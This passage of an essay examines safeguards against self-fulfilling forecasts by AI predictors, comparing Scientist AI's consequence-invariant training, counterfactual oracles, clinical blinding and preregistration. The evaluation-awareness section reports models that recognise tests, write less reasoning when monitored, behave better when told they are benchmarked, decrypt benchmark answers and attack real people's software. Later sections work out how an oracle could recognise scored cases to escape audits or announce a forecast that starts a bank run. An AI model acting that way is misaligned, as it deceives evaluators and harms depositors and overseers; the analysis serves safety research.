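Whether a predictor counts as invariant always depends on the prior. The mirror works only because the prior treats all announcements as equally likely. Bengio and colleagues note that if the prior were instead certain of one particular set of self-fulfilling announcements, the predictor that made them would match the posterior and so count as invariant. By this argument, a prior that was certain the system would steer toward 5 would make steering toward 5 acceptable. Any definition that the posterior always satisfies has this problem, so the design needs a prior and a dataset that nobody has arranged to produce a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues assume this condition and leave deliberate attacks on it for other work.

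Outsiders would also struggle to check the property. To show that a predictor violates it, they would need to find a symmetry of the whole world that moves the relevant events, then ask the predictor about both versions. Most real events have no obvious symmetric counterpart. If the past already determines an outcome, no permitted symmetry changes it, so the definition imposes no constraint. Bengio and colleagues treat invariance more as a specification for the training process to meet by construction than as a test of a finished model. They have argued that rewarding outcomes violates the formal definition in a standard class of cases, but the exact relation between the definition and the plain ban on signals is still open.

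I would therefore put more weight on the ban than on the formal property. An auditor can check whether the training code or the rule for choosing checkpoints uses information about the effects of released answers.

### Whether this settles the bank example

In the bank example, the ban removes the selection pressure toward 0.98, but it is not yet clear whether the rest of the design determines which number the public should hear.

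The formal definition helps little. It would treat 0.30 and 0.98 alike only if a reshuffling exchanged the two futures, and Bengio and colleagues guarantee such a reshuffling only if the two self-consistent answers have equal prior probability. Even equal prior probabilities would not make the outcomes match. If each announcement had a prior probability of 10 percent, the probability that 0.30 is announced and the bank fails would be 0.03, while the probability that 0.98 is announced and the bank fails would be 0.098. A reshuffling has to preserve probabilities, so it can't turn one event into the other.

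The definition would constrain training more if there were two identical banks and a public forecast could ruin either one. Swapping their names would then be a symmetry, so training could not favour predictors that ruined the first bank over predictors that ruined the second. But no such symmetry exists between a calm forecast and one that causes a panic, so this argument does not rule out training that favours one over the other.

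The posterior does not choose between the numbers either. Asked about each possible announcement, it gives the risk that would follow. Asked simply whether the bank will fail, it averages over what might be announced. If it put a 50 percent chance on no announcement, 30 percent on 0.30 and 20 percent on 0.98, its answer would be

0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.98 ≈ 0.41.

That answer is right as long as it stays private. Once published, it would be too high, because in this example publishing any forecast between 0.30 and 0.60 leads to a risk below the forecast.

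The *scaffold*, the ordinary code around the predictor, decides which questions to ask it and which answers to publish. Heitzig likewise argues that the problem of several self-consistent answers arises in Scientist AI's scaffold and not in its predictor. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that others can audit, and would let it prefer the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. Under this design, people have to write down a rule for the choice, rather than leave it to a training process that would have favoured 0.98 without anyone intending it.

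### Removing an interest and never creating one

Divestment removes an interest that already exists, and a broker's statement can prove the sale, whereas Scientist AI's developers want to avoid creating an interest in the first place. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a network with random weights has no coherent goals at the start of training and that the posterior has none at the end, so the danger is in any goals the network might acquire during training.

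This is also why Bengio and colleagues do not plan to build the predictor from an existing language model, though they think experiments with one could be informative. Such a model has already learned from text full of human aims, and often from people's ratings. Turning it into a disinterested predictor would be much closer to divestment, but nobody could list its interests beforehand or confirm afterwards that they were gone.

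## Blinding and predictors scored only on unread answers

Conflict-of-interest rules work only on interests that somebody can identify and remove. Blinding leaves the interest in place but withholds the information its holder would need to act on it. An assessor who hopes a drug works can't favour the treated patients without knowing who they are. On this view, an interest does no harm if its holder can't tell which answer would serve it.

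### What blinding hides, and from whom

*Planning a clinical research study* lists ways that knowing who received the treatment could distort a clinical trial. Participants who know they are in the control group may look for treatment elsewhere or drop out. Caregivers may adjust doses, add other treatments or pass their own hopes on to the patient. Assessors may see improvement where they expect it, and data analysts may make choices that favour the result they want.

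Drug trials usually maintain blinding by using a placebo that looks like the drug and having someone outside the trial team keep the code linking patients to treatments secret until the trial ends. Surgery is harder to disguise, but *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes trials of a palate implant in which the manufacturer loaded some delivery devices and left others empty, so even the surgeon did not know who received an implant. When patients and doctors must know the treatment, a trial can still have someone who does not know it assess the outcomes. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* found that few such trials do this.

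### Blind analysis in physics

A physicist measuring a constant of nature has no treatment group to hide, but usually knows what theory predicts or what the last experiment found. Every analysis contains mistakes. If a team looks hard for them when its result seems wrong and stops looking when the result seems right, the result will drift toward the expected value.

Blind analysis prevents this with a hidden offset. Suppose the data imply a value of 7.2, and a computer adds a secret number, 3.1, to every result the analysts see, so they work with 10.3. They can still find and fix errors, and they can compare one half of the data with the other because the offset cancels out of the difference. But they can't tell whether a correction moves the result toward the expected value or away from it. Once they agree that the analysis is finished, they remove the offset and publish the result, whatever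 it is.

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures the magnetism of a particle called the muon, built the offset into its equipment. Its result depended on the exact frequency of a clock, and two physicists outside the collaboration set that frequency and kept it secret. The team opened the envelopes containing the frequency in February 2021, after agreeing that the analysis was complete.

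### Rosenthal and Fode's rats

The best-known demonstration of what happens without blinding is *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963), by the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode. They gave twelve students five rats each to train in a T-shaped maze. They told six of the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. In fact, all sixty were ordinary laboratory rats, which Rosenthal and Fode had assigned at random.

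Each rat ran the maze ten times a day for five days. The supposedly bright rats averaged 2.32 correct runs a day and the supposedly dull ones 1.54. On the last day the averages were 3.26 and 1.83. The "dull" rats refused to leave the starting point on 29 percent of runs, compared with 11 percent for the "bright" ones.

With only twelve students, the size of the effect is uncertain. The cause is also unclear, because an expectation can affect either the behaviour being studied or how it is recorded. Students might have scored ambiguous runs in favour of rats they believed were "bright". But students with "bright" rats also said they handled them more, and more gently, and a calm rat may learn faster. If so, the false description of the rats was a performative prediction, which came partly true because the students acted on it. Blinding the students would have prevented both kinds of error.

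### Two assessors for the same patients

In some clinical trials, two assessors judged the same outcome, but only one knew which treatment each patient had received. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected such trials. These trials come close to an experiment on blinding itself, because the patients and their treatments are the same for both assessors.

A 2012 comparison of 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes found a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). A value below 1 means that unblinded assessors reported a larger benefit, so the average exaggeration was 36 percent. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports this result alongside others on subjective outcomes. On measurement scales, unblinded assessment increased the apparent benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40). For the time until an event such as a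 relapse, the ratio was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93). *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* attributes the bias mainly to assessors rating treated patients too highly.

Patients who report their own symptoms seem to add more bias than assessors do. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites an average exaggeration of 0.56 standard deviations when participants knew their treatment, and more in trials of invasive procedures.

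### Why a large comparison found no clear effect

The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Helene Moustgaard and colleagues, 2020), compared trials with and without blinding within each of 142 meta-analyses, which included 1,153 trials in total. For patient-reported outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios for unblinded patients was 0.91, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.34. The study found no clear average effect of blinding caregivers or assessors either. Moustgaard and colleagues concluded that blinding might matter less than most researchers believe, but advised keeping it until others had repeated the work.

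The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgements of the same patients, whereas MetaBLIND compared different trials, which also differ in their patients, doses and general quality. These differences add noise, which can hide a bias. The interval from 0.61 to 1.34 is compatible with a substantial exaggeration or with none.

The bias also depends on the type of outcome, because an assessor's hopes don't affect whether a patient has died. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01 for unblinded assessors when researchers pooled objective and subjective outcomes, although studies limited to subjective outcomes found a clear bias. Trials that use two assessors probably do so because someone expects judgement to matter, so Hróbjartsson's average may be too high for trials in general.

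*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 review, supports this account. It rated the evidence of assessor bias as moderate in certainty when it came from comparisons within trials and low when it came from comparisons between them. But the kind of outcome can't explain everything. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no effect of unblinded assessors on reported harms (1.00, 0.94 to 1.07), even subjective ones. It did find lower odds of harm when participants or health care providers knew the treatment. Blinding seems to matter most when the person who knows the treatment expects a certain result and is able to act on that expectation.

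### The counterfactual oracle

A predictor whose public forecasts affect events has a lot of room to act. The proposed safeguard that most resembles blinding is the *counterfactual oracle*, a predictor that is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for oracles, their term for AIs confined to answering questions. They deliberately assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent system that could persuade its users to release it.

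One round, with a hiding rate of 1 percent, goes as follows:

1. A user asks for the chance that a certain bank will fail, and the oracle produces a number.
2. A random draw, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, decides what happens to the number.
3. In 99 percent of cases, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the user read the answer.
4. In the remaining 1 percent, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see whether the bank fails, and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

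Armstrong and O'Rourke call the last case an *erasure*, written E. If F is the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and S the scoring rule, the oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E].

When E happens, nobody reads the answer o, so o can't affect F, and the guarantee of a proper scoring rule holds again. The best answer is 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F when nobody has seen the answer.

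For the bank, that value is 0.25. The next table uses squared error and the risks from the earlier example to compare two ways of scoring the same reports.

| Report | Expected loss if scored after publication | Expected loss if scored unread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | About 0.20 | 0.1875 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.72 |

When depositors hear no prediction, three in four banks survive. Scoring only unread answers therefore makes a predicted 0.98 chance of bank failure by far the worst of these reports, when it would otherwise be by far the best.

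The oracle has to answer without information about whether the draw will send its answer to readers. Every answer that people read scores zero, so with that information the oracle would have no incentive to be accurate when its answer was going to be read. Only accuracy can raise the score of an unread answer. Because the oracle can't distinguish the two cases, it has to give readers the answer that would score best if nobody read it.

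The oracle must also be unable to influence the draw. With squared error, the best possible score is zero and every mistake makes it negative, so an oracle that could influence the draw would do best by having its answers always read and so never scored. Adding a constant to the score could make the oracle prefer unread answers instead, but it would still have an incentive to influence the draw.

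### Training on randomly chosen cases

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that the scheme seems less unusual when described in ordinary machine learning terms. An erasure means that the developers have selected the current case for training. On this reading, a counterfactual oracle is a supervised learner, which is a system trained on examples with known answers. Its training examples are a random sample of the questions people ask it.

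Developers usually train such a system on an archive of past cases, but the archive goes out of date. A model that learned about bank failures before depositors could withdraw money by phone will misjudge how fast a run can develop. Continued training after release would keep the model current, but would also let the consequences of its answers affect its scores again. Scoring only randomly selected answers that are kept unread provides fresh cases without this problem. Because the selection happens after the model answers, the questions used for training can't differ systematically from the others.

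This reading also suggests that developers can correct the original design by skipping the learning update whenever an answer is published. A learning algorithm that treated the zeros for those answers as real scores would receive 99 uninformative signals for every useful one.

Consequence-invariant training forbids any reward based on what a released answer causes. Scoring predictors only on unread answers is compatible with this rule because an unread answer causes nothing. It would let Scientist AI's developers score some forecasts made after release, which an outright ban on such scores would prevent.

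### A forecast for a world without the forecast

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". It is a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it, so reading it makes its premise false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the reader cannot learn from the answer what will happen.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment shows how large this error can be. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company earned between 0 and 25. When the forecast was public, a company earned 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60 percent of the predicted amount. The network's error fell to zero only on unread forecasts.

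Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody heard a forecast. The network predicts 6, and once people hear this forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5. More training would not bring the network closer to it, because the network is trained to predict what the company would earn if nobody heard a forecast, and it already does that perfectly.

Publishing 0.25 for the bank produces a risk between 0.25 and 0.30, so readers get a slightly optimistic forecast and the bank probably survives. That result depends on the invented numbers, though. A bank in worse condition might have a risk of 0.65 with no announcement, and if its depositors reacted as in the earlier example, publishing that number would start the run.

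In other cases, the reader needs to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. For example, the intensive care patients discussed earlier have a 90 percent risk of death, which falls to 20 percent if a high forecast brings them extra care. A counterfactual oracle would report 90 percent, which would lead the doctors to provide the care the patients need and so make the forecast false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about warnings in general, arguing that people who ask about future dangers want self-defeating predictions.

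Heitzig's objection is therefore decisive for readers who want to know what will happen, but much weaker for those who want to know what would happen if they did nothing. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw needs to know what will happen, while a regulator deciding whether to rescue the bank needs to know what would happen without a rescue, and would be wise to keep that forecast private.

Some questions fit neither use unless people change what they do in the hidden cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer means something only if someone tries the treatment when the draw hides the answer. If doctors try it only after seeing a favourable forecast, the hidden cases will have no outcome to score.

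### Forecasts that reach the scored cases

Erasing an answer removes only that answer's influence, and other answers may contain much the same information. The forecast may therefore still have some influence after the erasure, although the mathematics assumes it has none.

Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle for the same kind of bank, with separate random draws. When the first company's draw hides its answer, the second company's answer is still public 99 percent of the time. Each oracle therefore learns the risk that follows the other's forecast.

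If both predictors begin near 0.25, each learns from cases in which depositors had heard the other's forecast of about 0.25, and revises its own slightly upward. The other then learns from cases in which depositors heard the revised forecast, and both rise to about 0.30. But if both begin above 0.60, perhaps because their first training data came from a banking panic, the same process raises their forecasts to nearly 0.98. Each predictor is accurate on its own scored cases, but together they recreate the problem that hiding answers was meant to solve.

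Armstrong and O'Rourke foresaw a version of this. They warn users not to put the same question to a second oracle after the first oracle's answer is erased, because the first oracle might predict that they will. It would then give 𝔼(F | E₁), the forecast for a world in which people read only the second oracle's answer. The users wanted 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the forecast for a world in which they read neither answer.

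A shared draw that hid both answers at once would solve the problem for two companies that cooperated. Competitors have little reason to agree to one, and hiding new answers doesn't make people forget a forecast they already know. This is a problem even for a single oracle that publishes every week, since depositors still remember last week's number when this week's is hidden. They might also treat a missing forecast as bad news in itself. In both cases, the scored risk is no longer the risk for a bank that nobody has heard anything about.

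### One question at a time

The argument that the oracle gains nothing from published answers also depends on the oracle optimising only its reward for the current question. Armstrong and O'Rourke enforce this by shutting the oracle down before anyone reads a published answer. But the shutdown doesn't determine what the oracle was optimising. A system built or trained to maximise its score over many questions could still use a published answer to improve its scores on later ones.

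As a rough calculation, suppose more questions about the same bank will follow. If the bank has already failed, their answers are obvious and their loss is zero. If it has survived and still has a 25 percent risk of failing, each question has an expected loss of about 0.19.

If the oracle announces 0.98 and the draw hides the answer, its expected loss on this question rises by 0.53. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the forecast raises the chance of failure by about 0.7, which reduces the expected loss on each later question by about 0.13. The manipulation lowers the oracle's total expected loss once there are about five later questions. The draw scores only 1 percent of answers, but this scales the increase and the reductions equally, so hiding answers less often would not deter the manipulation.

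Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks from a short list of permitted answers. They call it crucial that the reward cover only the next answer, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful one. The counterfactual oracle needs the same restriction. Developers can write it into the reward, but the scoring scheme alone can't guarantee that a trained network will have no concern for later questions.

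### The price of hidden answers

Scoring only hidden answers leaves few scored cases. An oracle that answers 10,000 questions about banks, with 1 percent of its answers hidden, learns from 100 of them. Estimating a risk of 25 percent from 100 cases gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which may be acceptable. But if only one question in a thousand concerns a bank on the edge of a run, the scored cases will probably include none of these. A question about the next ten years also takes ten years to score.

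Hiding more answers would provide more data, but hiding an answer can do harm. In the intensive care unit, a patient whose forecast goes unread gets no extra care. Of every 10,000 patients with the 90 percent risk, the draw would hide the forecasts of about 100, and roughly 70 of those 100 would die when they would otherwise have lived. No hospital could run the scheme in this form. Hiding answers does the least harm where the answers matter least, but nobody would need a highly capable predictor for those cases.

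*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which every real user gets an answer. Erasures happen only in the *planning world*, the model that the system uses to choose its answer. The system calculates which answer would be best if nobody were going to read it. Without real erasures, however, there are no real unread cases to check this calculation against, so the answers can be no better than the system's model of the world. The same problem arises when Scientist AI estimates the effects of answers that nobody has released.

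A mixed approach seems more practical. Developers could pretrain the predictor on an archive and hide answers only when doing so would do little damage. But the predictor could then learn to tell which questions might be scored, and the guarantee would cover only those.

### Models that recognise tests

Blinding fails when the people who are blinded work out what is being hidden from them. In drug trials, patients can infer from a dry mouth or a racing pulse that they received the real drug. In AI, the best-studied failure of this kind comes from *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

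The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) appeared on 2 December with a technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). Both mainly concern whether monitors can catch a model that does something undesirable. AISI found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

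*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the institute's figures on models recognizing evaluations. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. In OpenAI's own tests, AI agents wrote much less of this reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

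Models from several companies can recognize tests, including tests that aren't about safety. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model, when tested on finding obscure facts online, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

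A model that wonders whether it is being tested might still behave as it would elsewhere. Anthropic has tried to measure whether it does, using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. As cheema complains, these figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

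In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 percent without it, 53 percent with it). The work took a couple of days, and these results cover one environment and one change to the prompt, which peralice picked as the most "telling" of those in an earlier post. The size of the effect may therefore not hold elsewhere, but if it does, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises will make the model look several times more honest than it is.

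Models also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated beliefs about the test therefore don't reliably predict what it would do outside one.

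Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. But evaluators have to repeat this work for every new model, and judging by the figures for Mythos 5.2, they do not seem to be keeping up.

### Ignorance of the draw and ignorance of the situation

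Much of these models' training rewarded them for how they acted, so they are not pure predictors. Still, their record is evidence against any design that relies on a predictor not knowing what it is or how people use it. A predictor can't forecast the effects of public forecasts without knowing that AI systems make them, that people read them and that developers test the systems first. Removing this information from its data would make it worse at the questions where its influence matters, and a capable model might infer much of it anyway.

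The counterfactual oracle can be told far more, including every detail of the scheme and the hiding rate, as long as it can't predict the draw. Evaluators build an ordinary test before the model answers, and the test differs from real use in ways the model can notice. When the draw happens after the answer, the oracle can't tell which cases will be scored, because they are no different from the others at the time of answering.

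Shortcuts that help the predictor recognise scored cases weaken this protection. For example, developers might score only questions that resolve within a month, or mark the hidden cases in a file the predictor can read. A predictor that answered 0.98 whenever it expected to be read would lose 0.53 on each scored case it failed to recognise. If it recognised nine scored cases in ten, the average penalty would fall to about 0.05. If it recognised them all, the penalty would be zero, and an auditor who looked only at the scored cases would find no sign of dishonesty.

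Even a perfect draw removes only the stake that the scoring creates. The oracle can know that people will read 99 of every 100 answers without knowing which ones. Suppose it had acquired a goal that a bank failure would serve. Announcing 0.98 would worsen its score by 0.53 once in a hundred times, an average of about 0.005 per answer. The other 99 announcements would each start a run.

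## Preregistration and fixed rules for choosing an answer

Preregistration limits the choices an interested party can make, whereas blinding withholds information they could misuse. Its defenders assume that researchers have interests and know which result would serve them, but argue that this matters little if no decisions remain once the results are in. For example, a drug company that wants its trial to succeed can announce beforehand which outcome will count, when the trial will stop and which statistical test it will use.

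### What a plan fixes

Some preregistrations contain little more than a statement that a study will take place. A *pre-analysis plan* also sets out the hypotheses, the outcome measures, the rules for excluding data and the statistical tests. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and, before anyone knows the result, agrees to publish the study if the researchers follow it.

Preregistration and fixed rules are meant to prevent *p-hacking*, which is trying one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, give the example of the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University, which became famous for findings such as larger plates making people overeat. Investigators found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared,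 and journals retracted eighteen of its papers.

In the earlier example of a useless drug tested on five independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive was about 23 percent. If the company has to name one of the five as its main outcome in advance, the chance of a false positive on that outcome is 5 percent. The company can still report the other four, but readers will know that it did not choose them as the main test of the drug.

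### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent). All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

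Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a measure of cardiovascular health other than the main outcome the trial had named. If the investigators had been free to present their best result as the main one, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

Some other explanations don't fit the results well. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so they weren't testing treatments against stronger alternatives. Industry contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results. But two other changes could also have contributed. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute took a direct part in running most of the later trials.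 Kaplan and Irvin say that their data can't establish the cause.

Another reason for caution is that 12 of the 25 registered trials on their list received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Those trials must have registered after they began, so registration fixed the main outcome late, if at all, for about half the sample.

### Registered reports in psychology

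*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly sampled ordinary studies in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary studies but 44 percent of the registered reports.

A simple calculation shows why 96 percent is hard to believe. Let t be the share of tested hypotheses that are true and w the chance that a study detects a true effect. With a 5 percent rate of false positives, the expected share of positive results is

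tw + 0.05(1 − t).

Researchers often plan for a statistical power of 80 percent. At that level, even a field that tested only true hypotheses would get positive results 80 percent of the time. A rate of 44 percent would mean that about half the hypotheses were true.

Bias need not explain the whole difference, because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. The format also both fixes the analysis and guarantees publication, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

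### Specific plans and independent checks

*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) tests whether registration works without a detailed plan, using 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. P-hacking shows up in such data as an excess of results just past the threshold for significance.

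Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration by itself reduced p-hacking or publication bias. Registered trials that also had a pre-analysis plan showed fewer signs of both. Many registrations came without a plan, or with one too vague to restrict what researchers did once they had the data. More careful researchers may be more likely to write a plan, so the plans might not fully explain the difference. The null result for registration alone is still informative, because careful researchers presumably register more often too.

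A detailed plan also achieves little if nobody compares it with the finished study. In 2023 the psychologist John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on the benefits of good research practice. Laboratories at four universities had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new effects. UC Santa Barbara, one of the four, announced that the work showed that high replicability is achievable with large samples, preregistration and faithful replication.

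The journal retracted the paper in 2024. Jessica (2024) writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer had led to an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), lists a lack of preregistration for the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper said they were preregistered. It also lists the selection of outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". The paper itself recommended preregistration, but peer reviewers did not catch its false statement, and outside critics had to expose it.

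A plan therefore binds researchers only if it is specific enough to rule something out and if someone else checks the study against it.

### Results that researchers can see in advance

Preregistration also constrains researchers only if the results are not yet available when they file the plan. Medical trials usually meet this condition because the investigators have not yet treated the patients. A researcher who uses a language model to classify documents, however, can run the whole study privately, adjust the instructions until the desired result appears, and only then register it.

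Thomas and colleagues propose that such researchers register their study along with a list of eligible future models, then run it on the first one released. To test the idea, they took two questions with known answers. One was what share of peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written (presumably zero). The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days (50 percent). They tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if it moved the answer at least three percentage points in the desired direction.

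When they repeated the successful hacks on the next model released, 73.9 percent failed on the first question and 72.7 percent on the second. In a test they had preregistered, 6 of 7 hacks failed on a model that did not exist when they filed the plan. The method makes p-hacking harder, but roughly a quarter of the hacks in the larger test still worked.

Developers of a predictor could misuse a plan in the same way, by training a model, questioning it as often as they like, and then writing rules that it already satisfies.

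### Scientist AI's written rules

Developers of Scientist AI, whose training ignores the consequences of released answers, also make many choices before training starts. Bengio and colleagues fix the dataset for each training run and let developers choose checkpoints only by measures calculated from that dataset. In the bank example, the rule might be to keep the checkpoint with the smallest error on past bank failures that the developers had set aside.

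The audited criteria for the scaffold's choice of what to publish can include training error, calibration on the dataset, results on fixed test suites, how close a forecast is to being self-consistent, and the predicted risk of harm.

The most fully specified of these rules is the *guardrail*, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α compared with staying silent. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of harm.

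Suppose the harm is the bank's failure and α is 1. If no forecast is published, the risk is 0.25, or log-odds of −1.10. Publishing a forecast of 0.30 raises the log-odds to −0.85, an increase of 0.25, so the guardrail allows it. Publishing 0.98 raises them to 3.89, an increase of 4.99, so the guardrail blocks it. Anyone who has α and the predictor's estimates can repeat the calculation.

Other criteria on the list can give bad results even when the scaffold follows them exactly. If a question has no self-consistent answer, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to publish the forecast closest to the risk that follows it. For the intensive care patients described earlier, that forecast is 70 percent, which is 20 points below the resulting risk. Any higher forecast would be more than 50 points above the resulting risk.

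This rule therefore selects the same forecast as a score-maximising predictor would, and the patients get no extra care. The guardrail would allow the forecast, because publishing no forecast also leaves the risk at 90 percent. Choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm would mean publishing a number above 70 percent, which would be false but would get the patients treated.

A list of acceptable criteria thus has the same weakness as a preregistration without a detailed plan. It would constrain the scaffold only if developers also stated in advance which criterion takes priority.

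### A set of answers fixed by a rule

Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities rather than a single one, which leaves the scaffold nothing to choose. The danger is that when a question has several self-consistent answers, a capable system could learn to choose between them for its own ends. Heitzig does not treat influence itself as a defect, since people consult a forecaster because they want to be influenced.

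If the only rule is that the risk after the announcement must lie somewhere in the announced set, someone still has to choose which set to announce. For the bank, a set containing only 0.30 satisfies the rule, and so does a set containing only 0.98. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always satisfies it but gives the reader no information.

Heitzig's stricter test takes account of what readers might do with a set. Someone who hears "0.25 or 0.30" may settle on 0.30 and act on that alone. A *sub-answer* is any part of the set that a reader could settle on, including the whole set and the empty set, which stands for no answer. If f(C) is the risk that follows the announcement of a set C, the set passes when

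C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

In words, the set has to contain the risk that would follow each of its sub-answers, and nothing else. No reader can then make the answer wrong by narrowing it down. Several sets may pass, but a theorem by the mathematicians Knaster and Tarski guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others. Heitzig's rule is to report that smallest set, and the system can find it as follows:

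1. Estimate the risk if the system gives no answer, and start the set with that number.
2. Estimate the risk that would follow each sub-answer of the current set.
3. Add any new numbers to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. If the numbers approach a limit without reaching it, add the limit and check again.

The system announces nothing while it does this. It only estimates what would happen if it did.

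### Two possible intervals for the bank

With no announcement, the bank's risk is 0.25, so the set starts with 0.25. Suppose announcing 0.25 would raise the risk to 0.275, announcing 0.275 would raise it to 0.2875, and so on, with each step covering half the remaining distance to 0.30. If depositors who hear several numbers act on the highest, the set gains these numbers one by one and finally 0.30, where the process stops.

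A string of separate numbers is awkward to publish, and checking every sub-answer soon becomes impractical because the set can grow from 1 member to 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536. For simple questions about a probability, Heitzig therefore restricts the answer to an interval. Under two conditions, the interval runs from the risk with no announcement to the self-consistent answer that repeated corrections, starting from that risk, would reach. For the bank, the interval is 0.25 to 0.30.

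One condition is that the risk changes smoothly with the number announced and never falls when that number rises. The other is that announcing a range never leads to a risk outside those that announcing a single number from that range would produce.

The interval excludes 0.98 because corrections that start at 0.25 never get past the unstable answer at 0.60. Heitzig considers this correct, since a reader who started from the case with no announcement would not reach 0.98 either. But Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant, whose interval must include the risk with no announcement and every self-consistent answer. For the bank, these values are 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.98, so the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.98.

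Heitzig calls the choice between the variants "a real modelling decision" and leaves it open. Whichever variant the developers pick, the system has no discretion when a question arrives, but their choice still determines whether depositors hear that the risk may be as high as 98 percent.

### What the fixed rule costs

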